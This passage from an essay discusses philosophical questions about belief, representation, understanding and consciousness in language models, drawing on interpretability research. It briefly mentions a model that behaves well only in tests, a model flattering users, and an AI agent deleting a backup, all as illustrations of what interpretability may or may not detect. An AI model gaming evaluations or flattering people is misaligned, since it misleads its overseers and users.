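Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that their argument would be seriously undermined if someone found a hidden way in which such networks store beliefs separately. Research on language models provides some evidence of separate storage.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how MLP layers recall facts. The Golden Gate Bridge is represented as a direction across many neurons, and the layer's weights turn this direction into a sum of others, such as "in San Francisco", "opened in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss". The same weights do this for many other subjects. If instead one neuron responded to the bridge and one strong weight connected it to a feature for being in San Francisco, deleting that weight would delete the fact.

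A network can store many facts in the same weights and still allow one to be changed without changing the others. Suppose a layer has two weights, 2.2 and −0.4. For one subject the input is (0.6, 0.8), so the output is 2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1. For another subject the input is (0.8, −0.6), and the output is 2. Both weights contribute to both outputs. But changing the weights to 3.4 and 1.2 raises the first output to 3 and leaves the second at 2, because the two inputs are at right angles. If the inputs overlapped slightly, as they would in superposition, the change would also affect the second output slightly.

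Experiments on real models give mixed results. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to edit facts in a language model. After they edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit affected more than one memorised sentence, but less than a change of belief normally would in a person. Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to alter many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

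Beckmann and Queloz also cite a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of models' weights that matter only for a few inputs. The models became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but they could still reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. This suggests that stored facts can be partly separated from general abilities, but not that each fact can be separated from the rest.

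The Clouseau case is easier to reproduce in a model's activations. Researchers could give a model both facts about the butler's story and swap one at a time, much as Anthropic's researchers swapped Texas for California. Ramsey and colleagues objected that a belief can't be a pattern of activation, because people keep their beliefs while asleep. Chalmers's distinction between dispositional and occurrent beliefs answers this objection. A person has a *dispositional* belief even when not using it, and a network would store it in the weights. An *occurrent* belief is active at a particular moment, and a network would carry it in the activations. Clouseau's two beliefs are both stored, but the question is which was active when he made his inference.

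So the second premise is too strong for language models. They don't store each fact in a separate part of the network, but researchers can often find out whether a particular fact affected an answer. Neuroscientists will have to find out whether the same is true of human memory.

### Beliefs as patterns

The philosopher Andy Clark replied in 1990 that Ramsey and colleagues had described networks at the wrong level. Two networks with very different weights may still group their inputs in the same way. His example was NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English. Researchers found that the activations for different letters fell into groups, such as vowels and consonants, and that versions trained from different starting weights had similar groups. This is a good answer to the claim that networks with the same knowledge have nothing describable in common. But the groups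 correspond to categories, and a belief that dogs have fur also has to connect two categories.

Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a belief doesn't have to be a separate thing inside the head. In his view, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the details. Suppose a picture of black and white stripes has 900 dots, nine of which are the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes takes a few words, and listing the nine exceptions takes about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to specify any position. The stripes are therefore real, even though the picture doesn't match them perfectly.

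Dennett argued that beliefs are real in the same way, because attributing them to people lets us predict much of their behaviour from very little information. On this view, the edited model partly believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, because attributing that belief to it lets us predict its travel advice but not its answer to the reversed question. Dennett accepted that two observers might describe the same behaviour with different patterns, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which was right.

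This argument is a good defence of everyday talk about beliefs, since people can predict that a thirsty friend will get a drink without scanning the friend's brain. It works less well when people want to know what a system will do in new circumstances. Block's lookup table would fit the same patterns as a person, and a model that behaves well only in tests would fit the pattern of an honest model until someone used it outside those tests.

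### Horses, cows and the meaning of a neuron

If researchers find a separate state inside a network, they still have to say what it represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called one form of this difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose seeing a horse normally causes a certain state in someone's mind, but seeing a cow on a dark night also causes it. We want to say the state means "horse" and the person sometimes makes a mistake. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person is never wrong.

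Researchers who label a neuron may be unable to tell from its activity what it represents. If a neuron that usually fires for the Golden Gate Bridge fires weakly for another bridge, the firing may be an error, or the neuron may represent bridges in general. Likewise, a neuron that fires for both cats and cars could represent two kinds of object or one shape they share. Williams and colleagues note that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for a state inside the network (which philosophers call the *vehicle*) and for what that state represents (its *content*). An experiment can identify the vehicle exactly without settling its content.

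One answer relies on what causes the state. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is true only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability that it is true given the state is 1. Suppose a neuron fires 95 times for horses and five times for cows at night. When it fires, the probability of a horse is 0.95, but the probability of a horse or a cow at night is 1, so by Dretske's definition the neuron carries only the information that one or the other is present. Dretske therefore allowed a state to represent something without carrying that information every time.

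Fodor's own solution was that the mistakes depend on the correct cases. Cows cause the state only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause it if cows did not. This gives the right answer for the person in the dark, but it would be hard to test in a network, because an intervention that stopped a neuron from responding to horses might also stop it from responding to cows for unrelated reasons.

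A different answer appeals to how the rest of the network uses the state. It is puzzling that Shone and Dunlap's neuron responds to both John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". A state's use can still leave its content uncertain. If strengthening a feature makes a model write "Golden Gate Bridge", the feature might represent the bridge or just the words.

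Alternatively, a state may represent whatever it has the function of representing, even if it sometimes responds to other things. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped ancestors with hearts survive. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training can give a network's states functions in a similar way, because it keeps the changes that improve the network's predictions. Researchers could switch the horse neuron off and measure how the prediction error changes on training examples. If the neuron's responses to horses reduce the error and its responses to cows increase it, the responses to cows are mistakes. If both reduce the error, perhaps because both animals appear in texts about farms, "horse" is too narrow a label.

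I think this is the most useful answer for networks, because researchers have access to the training process and can run such tests. It also explains why interference between overlapping features counts as error. But it can't settle what a state represents when the difference never affected training. If every dumbbell in the training pictures had an arm attached, the network's history doesn't determine whether a state represents dumbbells or dumbbells with arms.

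### Conditions for representing something

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turned these ideas into three testable conditions, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi later adopted. Activations represent a property of the input only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information in its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

A language model may complete "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". If a probe can detect from the model's activations that the subject is plural, the activations carry that information. If removing the information makes the model produce the wrong verb more often, the model uses it. If researchers swap in the activations for a singular subject and the model writes "is", the activations have misrepresented the subject, which is still plural.

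Philosophers disagree about whether a state must be capable of being wrong to count as a representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls this condition redundant for its purpose of judging whether a model has beliefs, partly by their accuracy. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for representation needn't mention error. However, the disjunction problem gives researchers a practical reason to keep the condition. If they can't describe any input on which a neuron would be wrong, they have probably stretched its label to cover everything that activates it.

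### From features to beliefs and goals

A complete list of a model's active features would not show what the model believes or wants. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active. It might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the complete proposition isn't enough either, because a system can believe that lenders often deny loans to a certain group without having this as a goal.

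*Propositional attitudes* are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Chalmers proposes that interpretability researchers aim for *thought logging*, a running record of an AI system's most important propositional attitudes. A chess program's log might list a goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then a goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. A more ambitious log would also include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it.

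To distinguish beliefs from goals, researchers have to look at what a state does. Roughly, a system wants an outcome when it acts in ways that would produce that outcome if its beliefs were true. Suppose an AI agent has an active state that represents a company's backup as deleted. The agent might look for another copy if the state is a belief, or delete the backup if it is a goal.

Chalmers examined four existing methods:

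| Method | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which patches activations to locate a fact | Finds and edits a particular fact | Handles one chosen fact at a time, gives fragile results and doesn't yet cover goals |
| Probes | Can read some whole propositions | Researchers must choose the propositions and know which are true |
| Sparse autoencoders | List concepts that nobody chose in advance | Don't show how concepts combine, or whether the model believes or wants the result |
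| Written reasoning | Is already in sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Is often inaccurate and leaves out important steps |

One of the more promising studies he cites, by Feng and colleagues in 2024, used separate probes for names and countries, and another to determine which name goes with which country. Together they produced a list of propositions, such as "Greg lives in Italy". This method recovers some of the structure that a list of features lacks, but it works only for the kinds of sentences the researchers have prepared for.

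Chalmers also warns that a readable feature may not be a concept. A "sycophancy" feature that is active when a model flatters someone may reflect a habit, just as a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy.

Natural-language autoencoders, which came later, are closer to a thought log because they produce whole sentences. But those sentences can contain fabrications, and a log that included a made-up goal could be worse than no log.

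One objection to recording an AI system's beliefs and goals is that the system has no mind, and therefore has no beliefs or goals. Chalmers replies that the project doesn't require a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature and has a target in some sense, and researchers can define belief and desire broadly enough to cover such cases. This seems right for predicting what a model will do, but it leaves open whether the model has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

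### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three grades of understanding in language models rather than giving a simple yes or no. They start from the idea that understanding consists in grasping connections, and the grades differ in what a model connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responds to pictures and to descriptions in several languages. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and can track changes. The main example is Othello-GPT, which still chose legal moves when its training data left out every game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games. *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them, as when a network stops memorising sums and learns to add by rotation.

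There is a good case that the small networks that add have principled understanding, whatever their exact algorithm, because they learned something more general than a lookup table. The case is weaker for large models, because Beckmann and Queloz rely on circuits for particular tasks, and many of those circuits are incomplete.

They also raise the most serious objection themselves, which is that a model usually has a "motley mix" of mechanisms for the same task, and a principled one may work alongside memorised answers and crude shortcuts. Othello-GPT uses its internal board but also has simple rules for certain squares, and it appears to rely on the board less towards the end of a game. In studies of logical arguments, researchers found a circuit that handled the form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to its content could override it, so models were less likely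 to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd.

People rely on shortcuts too, so finding them in a model doesn't by itself show that the model understands nothing. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. On their account, a model has many mechanisms that mostly operate independently. Someone who sees only the right answers can't tell which mechanisms produced them, and so can't predict when the model will fail.

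They concede to critics that language models have trouble discovering a new rule after training, citing ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to test this. That evidence is now out of date, because later models score much higher on the first version of the test. But a high score doesn't show which mechanisms the models used to find the rules, so it doesn't answer the objection about shortcuts.

### Global workspace theory

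The idea of a mind as many processes with no central coordinator is harder to reconcile with the J-space, which matters for both reporting and silent reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a leading theory of consciousness.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a theory of the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for access to a workspace that can hold only a little at a time. Whatever gets in becomes available to all the other processes, so a person can report it, remember it and reason with it. The theory holds that being conscious of something *is* having it in the workspace. In Dehaene's version, information enters the workspace suddenly, through what he calls ignition. A faint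 image leaves only a brief trace, but a slightly stronger one sets off widespread activity that feedback between brain regions sustains.

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues divided the theory into four requirements for an AI system. The table lists these, with ignition added as a fifth:

| Requirement | Evidence from Claude | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised processes that work in parallel | Claude continued a Spanish text and broke lines correctly without relying on the J-space | Largely met |
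| A workspace with limited capacity and selective entry | The J-space part held at most 10 per cent of the variation, but nobody knows what makes a concept enter | Partly met |
| Availability to many processes | Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers to different questions | Largely met |
| Use of the workspace to direct other processes in turn | Deleting the strongest directions ruined two-step reasoning | Suggestive, but open |
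| Ignition sustained by feedback | The layers run once, in order, for each token | Not met within a token, open across tokens |

Two of the more favourable results should be read with some caution. The J-space's definition limits it to a few directions at a time, which partly explains its small capacity. Later layers can also read anything in the residual stream, whether or not it is in the J-space. The J-space's distinguishing feature must therefore be that many processes actually use it, and the experiments have tested only some of these processes.

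The lack of feedback within a token may not be decisive. Each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, and attention lets it reuse earlier activations, so information can persist and influence later processing. Whether this counts as the sustained activity Dehaene describes depends on whether the theory requires that kind of feedback or only its effects. Swapping and deleting concepts can't show ignition, but researchers could look for it by making a clue in the text gradually clearer and checking whether the concept's measured strength, and its influence on other processes, jumps at some point.

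Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argued in 2024 that if global workspace theory is true, agents built from language models are conscious or could easily be made so. Their argument relies on functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does, regardless of what it is made of. This is a reasonable way to apply the theory, because its requirements describe how information moves and don't mention neurons.

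Critics reply that availability differs from experience. Block distinguishes *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from *phenomenal consciousness*, in which there is something it is like to have an experience. The J-space experiments are evidence about access consciousness. Someone who thinks phenomenal consciousness consists in access consciousness will see them as progress on both, but Block would not. Supporters of integrated information theory, a rival account, hold that consciousness depends on the physical structure of causes within a system, so a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran.

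Chalmers considers extending thought logging to *consciousness logging*, which he thinks would be much harder. Researchers can define a goal by what it makes a system do, but no description of a computation by itself shows whether there is any experience. They would need a theory that connects computation to experience, and one candidate, global workspace theory, is still disputed even for people. In 2025, a large collaboration published a test of it against integrated information theory using recordings of human brain activity. The results challenged both theories. Workspace theorists had predicted a second burst of ignition when an image disappeared from view, but the researchers mostly failed to find it.
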